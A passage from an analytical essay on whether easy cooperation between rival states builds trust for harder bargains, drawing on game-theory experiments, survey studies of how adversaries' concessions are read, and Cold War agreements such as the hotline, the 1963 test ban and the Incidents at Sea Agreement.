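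If appearance does matter this much, that is not very reassuring for governments. Two agreements can cover the same subject and use the same vocabulary but give the parties opposite incentives. Officials who treat the first as a precedent for the second would then be relying on the resemblance rather than on anything they had learned about the rival.

### Success that people bring with them

Pairs coordinated so easily that Camerer and Knez could not compare successful pairs with unsuccessful ones. They therefore put 33 more students into groups of three, which often failed at the weak-link game. In the first period of the three-player dilemma that followed, 11 of the 15 students from successful groups chose 7, compared with 4 of the 18 from unsuccessful groups.

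This laboratory comparison also has a selection problem. The experimenters did not assign groups to succeed, and students inclined to cooperate may do well in both games. Camerer and Knez add that some of the successful groups had played more periods beforehand.

Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, found a similar pattern in dilemmas played only once. According to Camerer and Knez's summary of an earlier version, people who had succeeded in all eight previous stag hunts cooperated 65% of the time, and those who had succeeded in none cooperated 16%. Personal inclination could again explain part of that gap. But Ahn and colleagues also varied the matching, and past play had its strongest effect when people had faced the same person repeatedly instead of someone new each time.

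### A good record among ten people

The clearest failure of transfer is in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games* (Duffy and Fehr, 2017), which used a single game and changed only T, the payoff for defecting against someone who cooperates.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 20, 20 | 0, T |
| **A defects** | T, 0 | 10, 10 |

The game is a stag hunt when T is 10 or 15 and a prisoner's dilemma when T is 25 or 30. In the experiment, 140 University of Pittsburgh students played in 14 groups of ten. In every round, a computer paired each student anonymously with someone from the same group. Rounds were played in sequences, each with a five-in-six chance of continuing after every round, and the payoffs changed only between sequences. Each group played about 30 rounds of one game, about 30 of the other, and then returned to the first.

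The table shows how often students cooperated over all rounds of each stage.

| Order of games | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (T = 10), dilemma (T = 30), stag hunt | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| Stag hunt (T = 15), dilemma (T = 25), stag hunt | 68% | 5% | 67% |
| Dilemma (T = 30), stag hunt (T = 10), dilemma | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| Dilemma (T = 25), stag hunt (T = 15), dilemma | 10% | 63% | 12% |

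Students cooperated about as often in each game whether they played it first or second. The stag hunt with T = 15 is riskier than the one with T = 10 because its trust threshold is 0.67 rather than 0.5.

Cooperation could in theory have survived in the dilemma. If everyone cooperates until they meet a defector and defects from then on, a single defection eventually spreads through the whole group and harms the person who started it. None of the groups sustained cooperation.

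Students' expectations fell before anyone had seen a defection in the new game. In the groups that began with the safer stag hunt, students expected 88% of the others to cooperate in its first round. When the dilemma replaced it, they expected only 49% to cooperate, although nearly everyone had been cooperating for about 30 rounds. In the first round of the dilemma, 40% of them cooperated, compared with 60% of beginners in the same dilemma. With T at 25, the figures were 28% and 43%. If anything, students who had cooperated in the easy game were less likely than beginners to cooperate at the start of the hard one.

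Bad records occasionally carried over. One group that had learned to defect in the dilemma cooperated only 9% of the time in the stag hunt, compared with 78% to 91% for the other three groups in its position. Another group settled on defection in its opening stag hunt, and its cooperation never recovered. None of the 14 groups carried a good record from the stag hunt into the dilemma.

Duffy and Fehr acknowledge that their design may have encouraged students to change their behaviour when the payoffs changed. Students knew from the start that there were two sets of payoffs, and the screen showed one in red and the other in black. Some may have felt that the experimenters wanted them to respond to the change. But these cues are unlikely to explain much of the defection, because students who played the dilemma first, before any change in payoffs, also defected about 90% of the time.

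### Cooperation between two groups

States act through groups, and Cason, Lau and Mui (2019) studied a prisoner's dilemma between groups in *Prior interaction, identity, and cooperation in the Inter-group Prisoner's Dilemma*. The groups played it only once, so cooperating could not earn them a later reward. Without earlier contact, 8% cooperated, compared with 42% when members of the two groups had first played a coordination game with one another. Their earlier account of the work, *Identity, Bounded Rationality, and Coordination in the Inter-Group Prisoner's Dilemma*, reports that also letting the groups communicate raised cooperation by 700% over the starting level, to about two-thirds.

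A survey after the experiment and an analysis of players' chat messages both showed that people had come to care more about the other group. On this account, the easy game changed players' preferences, whereas reassurance in Kydd's sense only reveals the preferences players already have.

Cason and colleagues point out that if players care about each other's payoffs, a prisoner's dilemma in money can become a stag hunt in their preferences. Suppose a player in Duffy and Fehr's game, with the temptation payoff T at 25, values each point the other side receives at a fraction *w* of a point of their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 20 + 20*w*, while exploiting the other side is worth 25, because the victim gets nothing. The player prefers mutual cooperation if *w* is above 0.25. Raising T to 30 raises this threshold to 0.5.

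Even a player who cares about the other side may still defect. With *w* at 0.4 and T at 25, mutual cooperation is worth 28 to the player and exploitation 25, but cooperating alone is worth 10 and mutual defection 14. By the formula for the trust threshold, cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side will cooperate is at least 4/(4 + 3), or 57%. Each group therefore has to care about the other and expect it to cooperate, which may be why communication added so much.

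### Why the results differ

The size of the temptation to defect cannot explain why Camerer and Knez's pairs cooperated and Duffy and Fehr's groups did not. The payoffs can be compared by measuring them against the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In Camerer and Knez's dilemma, this gain was 60 cents, and exploiting a cooperative partner brought another 60 cents. In Duffy and Fehr's, the gain was 10 points, and exploiting a partner brought another 10 points when T was 30 and only 5 when T was 25. The loss from cooperating alone equaled the gain in both experiments. Relative to the gain, the temptation was therefore no stronger for Duffy and Fehr's groups, and it was weaker for eight of the 14.

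The experiments differed most in the chance of meeting the same person again. A Chicago student who exploited a partner had to face that partner in the next period, while a Pittsburgh student had only a one-in-nine chance of doing so. Fixed partners were not enough by themselves, because the Chicago students who played only the dilemma also had them and mostly defected. Most likely, the easy game gave each pair a shared expectation of cooperation, and repeated contact with the same partner made that expectation worth acting on. The Pittsburgh students had excellent evidence that the other nine could cooperate, but no direct way to reward or punish any one of them.

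Temptation does explain why these dilemmas differ from games in which nobody gains by cheating. Devetag (2001), in *Precedent Transfer in Coordination Games*, had groups of seven students in Trento play a coordination game for 14 periods and then the weak-link game for another 14. The first game was more forgiving because one uncooperative player could ruin only the highest payoff. Choosing the number 4, for instance, paid 4 points as long as at least four people chose it. Devetag also tried a version in which each extra person who chose the same number slightly raised the payoff.

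Of the 12 groups that played the forgiving game first, seven learned to choose 7 together in it, and six of those seven later did so in the weak-link game. One other group succeeded only in the weak-link game, bringing the total there to seven out of 12. None of the 11 groups that played the weak-link game first succeeded in it, and ten of them ended with at least one player choosing 1, the worst possible result. Devetag assigned students to the two orders at random, so the difference is good evidence that the easier game helped.

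A good precedent did not help at once. Only one group had everyone choosing 7 in the first period of the new game, and the others needed several periods to return to that level. Bad precedents carried over less consistently. After failing at the weak-link game, four of five groups succeeded in the basic forgiving game, but only one of six did in the version with extra payoffs. For governments, going from the easy game to the hard one is like moving from one technical standard to a more demanding one, not like agreeing to a limit that each side would like to evade.

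People's early experience of cooperation may also affect how they behave in later games. In Peysakhovich and Rand's *Habits of Virtue* (2015), which Duffy and Fehr cite, randomly paired strangers played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, keeping the same partner throughout each game. Some people played games that were likely to last many rounds, which made cooperation easy to sustain, and others played games likely to end quickly. Everyone then played several one-shot games, including one in which they could share money with someone who had no power to respond. People used to cooperation were more generous in these games.

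Cooperation did carry over here, even to new partners. This may be because Peysakhovich and Rand's players had learned to cooperate in a game where they could gain by cheating, whereas the Pittsburgh students had learned in a stag hunt, where they couldn't. If so, the best preparation for a hard agreement is a smaller one in which both sides could also gain by cheating. However, neither experiment compared the two kinds of preparation directly, and generosity towards a stranger differs from keeping a bargain with a rival.

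Communication helps most when fear is the only obstacle to cooperation. In *Between-Group Communication and Conflict Resolution in Assurance and Chicken Games*, Bornstein and Gilula let two groups of three talk to each other before choosing whether to compete. Every group that played the assurance game, which has the same structure as a stag hunt, reached the best outcome for both sides.

Discussion can also increase cooperation even when it doesn't mention the dilemma to come. In *Encouraging cooperation* (2008), participants who discussed an unrelated coordination task with real consequences later cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma, both with their own group and with the other group. Merely dividing people into named groups had weak effects. The discussion seems to have reminded participants of a general norm of cooperating, and they probably learned little about any particular partner.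 Such a norm would help states cooperate only if they still followed it after considering what they could gain by cheating.

Governments also rarely finish an easy negotiation before a hard one begins. They conduct many at the same time, and experiments on simultaneous games have had mixed results. In Duffy and Fehr's summary, Bednar and colleagues (2012) found that people behave differently when they play two games at once than when they play either alone, and that the difference depends on how complex the games are. Another experiment found that two coordination games of different complexity did not influence each other when played at once, although success in one carried over when people played them in sequence. A third found that people playing two identical games at once mostly treated them separately. Running easy talks alongside hard ones may therefore help the hard ones less than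 completing the easy talks first, but none of these experiments settles how governments should order negotiations.

### Students and governments

The most obvious difference between these players and governments is the stakes. In a single round, a Pittsburgh student who cooperated while the other player defected earned 10 cents less than if both had defected, and a Chicago student earned 60 cents less. Both could earn more in the next round. A state that keeps to an arms limit while its rival secretly breaks it may have no chance to recover. People grow more cautious even when the stakes rise by only a few points, so these experiments probably overstate how readily governments would rely on past cooperation when making a dangerous choice.

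In these experiments, the hard game followed the easy one in the same session, often within the hour. A security bargain may come years after the technical agreement that was supposed to prepare for it, and by then other events will have shaped what each side expects. The experiments measured how an easy success affects the next decision, but not how long the effect lasts.

Players also see exactly what everyone stands to gain. The Pittsburgh students adjusted as soon as T changed because the new payoffs were on the screen. A government has to guess what its rival would gain by cheating on a limit, and it may not find out for years whether the rival has cheated. With no better evidence, it might rely more on the rival's record. It might also dismiss that record because it cannot tell which game the rival thinks it is playing.

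Most participants had no history with each other, while rival states have a long one. In an experiment by Cheung, an economist at the University of Sydney, larger gains from cooperating increased cooperation between groups only if the groups had not interacted before. If a history of conflict makes people less responsive to the benefits of cooperation, experiments on strangers will overstate how easy it is to win over a rival.

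Ahn and colleagues' result implies that much of the benefit of past success depends on keeping the same people, so replacing officials could destroy it. But newcomers can build on past success if someone tells them about it. In one of Camerer and Knez's sessions, four pairs first succeeded at the weak-link game, and then each took in a third player who had seen the pair's past choices. All four groups chose 7 in every later period of that game. In the dilemma that followed, 9 of the 12 players chose 7 in the first period, and 3 did in the last. The session had no comparison group, so it cannot show what caused the early cooperation, but it suggests that governments should keep good records of what a rival did and brief incoming officials on them.

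Gong, Baron and Kunreuther note in *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty* that earlier research had generally found groups less cooperative with each other than individuals are. Their own experiment found the same in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but groups cooperated more than individuals when the outcomes were partly random. Experiments on pairs of individuals may therefore overstate or understate how much governments would cooperate, depending on how uncertain the consequences are.

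The rise in cooperation that Cason and colleagues found is probably the hardest result to reproduce between states. It came with greater concern for the other group, and their participants owed nothing to anyone outside the experiment. Officials act for citizens who expect them to put their own country first. A negotiator who has grown fond of a foreign counterpart still has to persuade a cabinet, a legislature or a party leadership that doesn't share that fondness. A government could care a little about a rival's welfare and still care far too little to give up a military advantage.

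The more hopeful experiments are, however, closer to international politics in one respect. Two great powers do not meet at random, and neither can leave the relationship. They resemble Camerer and Knez's fixed pairs more than Duffy and Fehr's groups of ten, so an easy success could give them a shared expectation that each has a continuing reason to honour. But among the Chicago pairs, the number of students choosing 7 fell from 16 in the fourth period to 9 in the fifth, which they knew was the last. A state that believes one breach would give it a decisive and lasting advantage is in much the same position as a player in that last period.

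## How people read conciliatory acts by an adversary

In Kydd's model, a state that sees its rival make a concession knows what an untrustworthy state would have lost by making it, and raises its trust by the right amount. Real officials may doubt that the rival gave up anything, or think it had no choice. A real sacrifice builds trust only if the people who see it interpret it roughly as the model assumes.

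### Kydd's model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money at Purdue University. In 18 sessions, players met a new random partner for each of 24 to 43 games, which produced 8,046 observations. Each player's payoffs made them either trustworthy or untrustworthy. In the second round, both types got nothing for cooperating alone and 33 cents for mutual defection. A trustworthy player got $1 for mutual cooperation and 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner. For an untrustworthy player, those two amounts were reversed. With these payoffs, the trust threshold is 0.5.

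Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was a third, a half or two-thirds. The first round had the same payoffs multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2. The table shows who should cooperate in that round according to the model.

| First-round stakes relative to second | Share of total stakes | If a third of players are trustworthy | If two-thirds are trustworthy |
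|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 17% to 38% | The trustworthy and some of the untrustworthy | Both types |
| 0.8 to 1 | 44% to 50% | Only the trustworthy | Both types |
| 2 | 67% | Nobody | Only the trustworthy |

After the first round, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type, and said how confident they were. They earned 50 cents if the guess was right. The experiment measured trust directly, as a probability, before the second round.

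Players broadly behaved as the model predicted. Trustworthy players cooperated about equally often when the first round was worth 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 of the second, and less often when it was worth more than that. Untrustworthy players cooperated much less often when the first round's value rose from 0.2 to 0.4. As a result, trustworthy players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Players seem to have understood this, because a partner's cooperation raised their trust more when the stakes were higher.

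These percentages roughly indicate how much each move revealed. If the three levels of initial trust were equally common, half of all players were trustworthy. A cooperative move at the lowest stakes then multiplied the odds that a player was trustworthy by less than 1.5, and one at the highest stakes multiplied them by more than 5. Someone who initially saw a one-in-three chance that a player was trustworthy would raise that probability to at most 0.43 after cooperation at the lowest stakes, still below the threshold, and to about 0.74 after cooperation at the highest stakes.

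But the players cooperated much less than the model predicts. Under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust, it predicts that pairs of trustworthy players will always cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the levels of trust, their actual rate peaked at just over 40%, when the first round held 38% of the total stakes. Pairs in Andreoni and colleagues' two-stage dilemma also did best when the first stage held 35% to 40% of the stakes.

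Initial trust also mattered more than Kydd's conclusion suggests. When two-thirds of players were trustworthy, trustworthy pairs cooperated in the second round up to 54% of the time. When only a third were, such pairs cooperated only 20% to 40% of the time, even at moderate stakes. Yoder and Haynes began with trials at this low level of trust and added higher levels after seeing how rarely people cooperated.

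Much of the shortfall came from excessive caution. Among trustworthy players who would have earned more on average by cooperating in the first round, given how others actually behaved, 43% defected. When initial trust was high and the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second, players who cooperated in the first round earned an average of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for those who defected. Trustworthy players who defected in the first round also learned less about their partners. After a partner cooperated, their trust rose by 0.19, compared with 0.25 for trustworthy players who had also cooperated. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the trustworthy players who cooperated.

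Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people make the worst-case assumptions that offensive realists attribute to all states. They acknowledge that risk aversion may explain part of the caution. Players behaved much the same at the end of a session as at the start, so practice did not make them less cautious.

The laboratory was an easy test for reassurance because the payoffs were known and the partners had no history. Officials may reason more carefully than students do, but in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer examined 162 comparisons of political elites and ordinary citizens in the same experiments and found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions.

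### The same concession, different conclusions

The Purdue players all learned the true chance that a partner was trustworthy, but people judging a foreign government have to estimate it themselves, and their estimates differ widely. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) examines how these differences affect the way people read a costly signal. It reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals drove Americans' opinions of Iran further apart.

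An adversary's concession can widen disagreement about whether to trust it, as a made-up example shows. One American thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Iran is trustworthy, and a more sceptical one puts it at 0.2. If both believe a trustworthy Iran was three times as likely as an untrustworthy one to accept limits on its nuclear programme, their estimates rise to 0.82 and 0.43, and the gap between them hardly changes. But suppose the sceptic thinks sanctions would have forced almost any Iranian government to sign, and that a trustworthy one was only 1.2 times as likely to do so. The sceptic's estimate then rises to just 0.23 while the other American's still rises to 0.82, so the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.59.

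Kertzer and colleagues attribute the pattern to motivated scepticism, the tendency to dismiss information that conflicts with one's beliefs. But the sceptic in the example is applying Bayes' rule correctly to a different view of what sanctions can do. The difference matters to a government that wants to reassure sceptics, because people who attribute Iran's concessions to sanctions might be persuaded by one it made without them, while people who simply reject unwelcome evidence would find another reason to dismiss it.

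Political leaders also differ in how they read signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018) reports an experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a foreign leader's threat seem more serious. Members' outlook on foreign policy affected how credible they found these signals more than their military or political experience did. The experiment tested threats rather than reassurance, but the result suggests that experienced politicians do not all read costly acts the same way.

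Advisers may not correct a leader's mistakes about an adversary. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes compared people who assessed an adversary alone with people who did so in small groups. The groups began with higher estimates of the adversary's resolve and revised them less when they received new information. If governments judge a rival's trustworthiness in the same way, a conciliatory act made after a cabinet has formed its opinion will change that opinion less than it would change a single minister's.

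Observers may struggle to see how much an act costs. Quek, whose experiments found most low-cost signals of resolve no more credible than free ones, points out that real acts combine several kinds of cost. An American nuclear base abroad, for example, signals a commitment to defend the host country. The specialised storage at existing airbases cost $384 million to build, but he estimates that maintaining a single base costs about $260 million a year, so an observer who notices only the construction will underestimate the commitment. Quek also notes that policymakers rarely explain their own costly signals in terms of sunk costs, so they may not look for such costs when a rival acts.

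### Pressure, weakness and character

Mercer thought people credit circumstances for an adversary's welcome acts, but Jervis had argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to credit themselves. They overestimate how much their own policy caused the rival to do what they wanted, yet when the rival does something they dislike, they see a hostile plan and overlook the possibility that it was responding to them. A leader who believes that pressure produced a concession has a reason to apply more pressure, even though the concession was meant to reduce it.

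Ole Holsti's 1962 study of John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, gives the classic example. In 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and suggested that the men would go to work on more powerful weapons. He may have been partly right, since Khrushchev was relying more on nuclear arms. But Dulles also treated Soviet hostility as a sign of Soviet character, so no Soviet behaviour, friendly or unfriendly, could have changed his opinion.

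People also think less of a proposal when an adversary makes it, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. The plan seemed even-handed or favourable to the United States to 90% of respondents when the researchers attributed it to Reagan, 80% when they attributed it to unnamed analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to Gorbachev. Some suspicion is sensible, because a rival presumably proposes what suits it, but these respondents rated identical terms differently depending on who was said to have proposed them.

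Group discussion does little to reduce reactive devaluation. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), by Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne, reports three large experiments in which groups were as prone to this and similar biases as individuals. Giving a group a leader or more diverse members did not help much.

### American and Chinese readers

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek looked for these biases through matching survey experiments in China and the United States, with data from 2016. Abbe (2026) describes the results in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College. Respondents considered military confrontations set in the South China Sea and Hawaii. In both countries they attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones, but the Chinese judged American intentions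 far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese intentions.

Some respondents first had to consider how the other side saw the situation, an exercise diplomats often recommend. This made Americans more willing to answer de-escalation in kind, but Chinese respondents took American de-escalation as a sign of weakness and became more inclined to escalate. When people already think an adversary is aggressive, imagining its view may simply remind them of its supposed aggression.

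*Patriotism or Pressure* (2025), another analysis of survey and experimental data from the two countries, reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, while nationalism consistently increased it. The effect of perspective-taking therefore seems less settled than the influence of people's existing attitudes. An experiment in Zhejiang province that Abbe cites may help explain why the findings conflict. Students who took a partner's perspective sent the partner more money in a cooperative setting and less in a competitive one.

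The Chinese respondents' harsher judgments are surprising given research on culture. Abbe reviews many studies in which Americans were quicker than East Asians to explain behaviour by a person's character, while East Asians considered a wider range of causes. If people judged foreign rivals the same way, the Americans should have shown the stronger bias. Respondents' beliefs about the particular rival appear to have outweighed this cultural difference.

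Those beliefs have changed since 2016. Abbe cites Pew Research Center polling in which the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. By 2026, 27% viewed China favourably, up from 14% in 2023, but 71% still viewed it unfavourably. Abbe suggests that Americans may now respond to conciliation more like the Chinese respondents did.

Dislike can also distort judgments of resolve. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings*, found that people with negative feelings towards China expected it to be more resolute in a crisis. These feelings predicted people's estimates of its resolve about as well as their views of its military and economic power did. Someone who considers China hostile and determined has little reason to believe that a concession reflects a change in its intentions, and may suspect a tactical pause.

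For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. The professionals held a wider range of opinions on China than the polls might suggest, but many described groupthink or "hawkflation" in Washington. An official who privately finds a Chinese gesture convincing may therefore hesitate to tell colleagues, and a leader could underestimate how many advisers have changed their minds.

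A conciliatory step can still improve people's opinion of an adversary, though not necessarily their trust in it, when they care about the subject of the step. In May 2025, after months of rising tariffs, the United States and China agreed in Geneva to lower them. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that the agreement improved Chinese attitudes toward the United States. A likely reason is the importance of trade to the Chinese public. 56% of Chinese respondents chose trade and economic ties as the most important basis of the relationship, while 27% chose common security interests. Both governments also cut their tariffs together, which made it harder to see the step as one side's surrender.

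### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals from indices, which helps explain why the same act can persuade one observer and not another. A signal has a meaning that states have agreed on or come to understand, such as a diplomatic note or a formal promise. Honest and dishonest states can send it equally easily. An index is behaviour that observers believe is tied to a state's real abilities or intentions, so a dishonest state would struggle to fake it. A promise to withdraw troops from a border is a signal, while their actual withdrawal is an index of reduced readiness to attack across it.

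Kydd's costly signals work as indices in Jervis's sense, because they persuade only when observers believe an untrustworthy state would not have sent them. That belief comes from the observer's theory of how the rival behaves, such as the Cold War view that linked Soviet repression to Soviet foreign policy. Jervis warned that once a state knows which indices its rival watches, it can manipulate them.

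In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo tested which evidence governments rely on to judge an adversary. She compared British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with American assessments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. Leaders relied mainly on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from personal meetings. Intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to track. Neither group gave consistent weight to acts that required sacrifice or risk from the adversary, which theorists consider the most informative.

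Personal impressions of an adversary can mislead as well as inform. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote that he seemed to be a man whose word could be relied on. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped convince him that the Soviet leader wanted a different relationship, and he was largely right. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same Soviet policies but remained suspicious.

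A government trying to reassure a rival has more than one audience. A summit may impress the rival's leader but not its intelligence agency, which still sees the same missiles in place. Technical cooperation can fail to influence either, because it mostly involves mid-level officials and leaves military forces unchanged.

### Small gestures and hostile beliefs

The evidence gives little reason to expect a small gesture to overturn a government's belief that its rival is hostile. Even the smallest first step at Purdue involved a sixth of the total stakes, far more than an agreement on technical definitions would. If such an agreement multiplies the odds that the rival is trustworthy by 1.5, a government that starts with a probability of 0.1 would move to about 0.14. Six such agreements would raise the probability above 0.5 if each were independent evidence, but they seldom are, because a rival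 that finds one easy agreement convenient will probably find the others convenient too.

Small gestures may be easier to accept, though. The receiving side risks little by accepting them, and its hawks have less to denounce as a trap. Small gestures may also be less likely than a major concession to look like weakness, which was how the Chinese respondents read American de-escalation. To test this, researchers would have to vary the size of the concession in the same confrontation. But if hawks can accept a gesture without changing their view of the adversary, they will probably keep that view. The gesture may bring a reply in kind and further contact without increasing trust on either side.

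Timing could make a modest act more informative. If observers dismiss concessions they attribute to pressure, a government should learn more from one its rival makes while strong and under no sanctions or deadline. Dulles could cite the Soviet economy to explain away a cut of 1.2 million men, but he would have had more trouble explaining away a smaller cut by a rival that could easily afford to keep the troops.

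## Hotlines, incident agreements and arms limits between rival states

The United States and the Soviet Union reached both easy and hard agreements between 1963 and 1988. If the easy agreements built trust that the hard ones needed, the easy ones should have come first, the hard ones should have exposed at least one side to a serious risk, and the leaders who accepted that risk should have had the earlier cooperation in mind.

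### The thaw of 1963

People who favor starting with small agreements often point to the summer of 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline and to ban most nuclear tests within seven weeks of each other.

The Moscow-Washington hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Diplomats had raised the idea in 1958 without success (Miller 2020). During the crisis, messages between the capitals travelled so slowly that Khrushchev broadcast a reply to Kennedy on Radio Moscow (Simon and Simon 2020, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*). Washington proposed a direct line that December, and Moscow accepted on 5 April 1963, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines*. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June. The crisis had shown them that they could stumble into a war neither wanted, and a direct line reduced that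 danger whatever each thought of the other's aims.

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) also lists the hotline as a result of the speech, but Moscow had accepted the hotline two months earlier.

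In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a trial of the idea behind GRIT, Osgood's plan for reversing an arms race through reciprocated gestures. In the passages that the Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, he argues that the gestures succeeded almost too well, because Moscow began offering initiatives of its own, which Washington had to match to maintain the new mood. West Germany objected, an American election was approaching, and by autumn the thaw had stalled.

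It is unclear whether Kennedy meant to run any such experiment. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) says he knew Osgood's book, and lists further reciprocal steps on defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of nuclear material. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech.

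The test ban required little trust. Washington had sought a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958, as Goodby notes, so the goal predated the speech. A complete ban would have needed inspectors, because instruments abroad could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections Moscow would allow. The treaty they signed in August 1963 left out underground tests, which both sides continued to conduct. Each side could detect most other tests from outside the other's territory.

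Talks on limiting missiles began in November 1969, after six years in which both countries had built many more missiles. The New York Review of Books (1970) argued that the talks could and should have begun in 1963. If the thaw had built trust for harder bargains, they might have followed it quickly.

### The hotline in later crises

By the late 1960s the superpowers had faster ways to communicate, but their leaders kept using the hotline. Simon and Simon think this is because using it became a way to propose a temporary change of roles, in which the two leaders would act as if they trusted each other until the crisis ended. Simon and Simon expect such a proposal to work only if both leaders think they are in a crisis, the exchange stays private between them, and they do not already trust each other personally.

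Their cases are the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, in which the superpowers backed opposite sides and avoided fighting each other. They had few Soviet documents. They also chose two crises that ended well, so they cannot compare the hotline's successes with its failures. They argue that acting as if one trusts someone has the same effects on behaviour as trusting them, but even on their account the hotline does not remove the distrust between the two states. Their argument may hold during a crisis, but acting as if they trust each other only until the crisis ends gives neither side a reason to accept an arms limit afterwards.

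In March 1977, President Carter used the hotline to send a message meant to help the talks on a second missile agreement. Moscow rejected his proposals for deep cuts that same month.

### The naval agreement and the missile freeze of 1972

American and Soviet warships harassed each other for much of the 1960s. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, both navies accepted rules for manoeuvring near each other and promised not to simulate attacks. The agreement is probably the Cold War's most successful confidence-building measure, an arrangement that reduces fear without limiting weapons. But it could not have led to the first major limits on nuclear missiles, because the two countries signed it on 25 May 1972, just one day before the missile accords known as SALT I.

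The timing of the talks supports the same conclusion. Washington proposed naval talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. The first round took place in October 1971, when the missile talks had been running for nearly two years, so the naval talks could have helped the missile talks during their last seven months at most.

One part of SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that the Soviet Union had recently overtaken the United States in land-based missiles, so the freeze preserved a Soviet lead. But it allowed both sides to put several warheads on each missile, a technology in which the Americans were ahead. The other part, a treaty on missile defence,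 limited each country to two defended sites. This left most of each population exposed to the other's missiles, although neither side had a defence that could have prevented that. Satellites could count launchers and large radars, so neither government had to rely much on the other's word.

The naval talks show little sign of having changed anyone's view of the other side's intentions. In remarks published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, a speaker at a celebration of the Russian navy's 300th anniversary said the agreement came from a "cold-eyed assessment" of how an incident at sea could escalate. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, quotes a March 1972 conversation in which Nixon and his chief arms negotiator tried to judge whether the Soviet delegation was serious. The negotiator's evidence was that the Russians were working more normal hours and drinking less.

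### What the two navies learned

The naval agreement built trust between the officers who ran it. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) describes the first of its required annual meetings, held in Washington in 1973. After an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, the American admiral, John Weinel, joked to his counterpart, Vladimir Alekseyev, that his men had not finished searching it. Alekseyev took the joke well and praised Weinel's honesty to others. The meeting led to a protocol extending the ban on simulated attacks to cover merchant ships.

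Incidents fell substantially over the next decade. Relations had also improved for part of that time, so the agreement may not explain the whole decline. Events in 1983 are better evidence of its effect. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then obstructed the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped. At the next annual meeting, the Soviet officers worked hard to restore confidence. An American delegate thought they valued the agreement partly because it set their navy apart from the other Soviet services.

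This success had no visible effect on arms control. Later in 1983, after NATO began deploying new missiles in Western Europe, the Soviet Union walked out of all arms control talks. *Trust or verification* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) describes how officials in the first Reagan administration assumed that Moscow was cheating on its treaties and took any apparent compliance as an attempt to hide the cheating. Good conduct by Soviet ships, however consistent, could not have made Moscow look more trustworthy to officials who reasoned this way.

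The naval agreement probably worked because its rules were easy to check and both sides wanted the same result. A captain could see at once whether a Soviet destroyer was keeping its distance, and neither navy wanted a collision. These conditions did not hold for missile limits. FAS also points out that the agreement did not limit the size, weapons or structure of either fleet.

The working relationship under the Incidents at Sea Agreement (IncSea) outlived the Soviet Union. In 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea, American and Russian officers toasted the agreement's fortieth anniversary (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

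### Apollo-Soyuz and the end of détente

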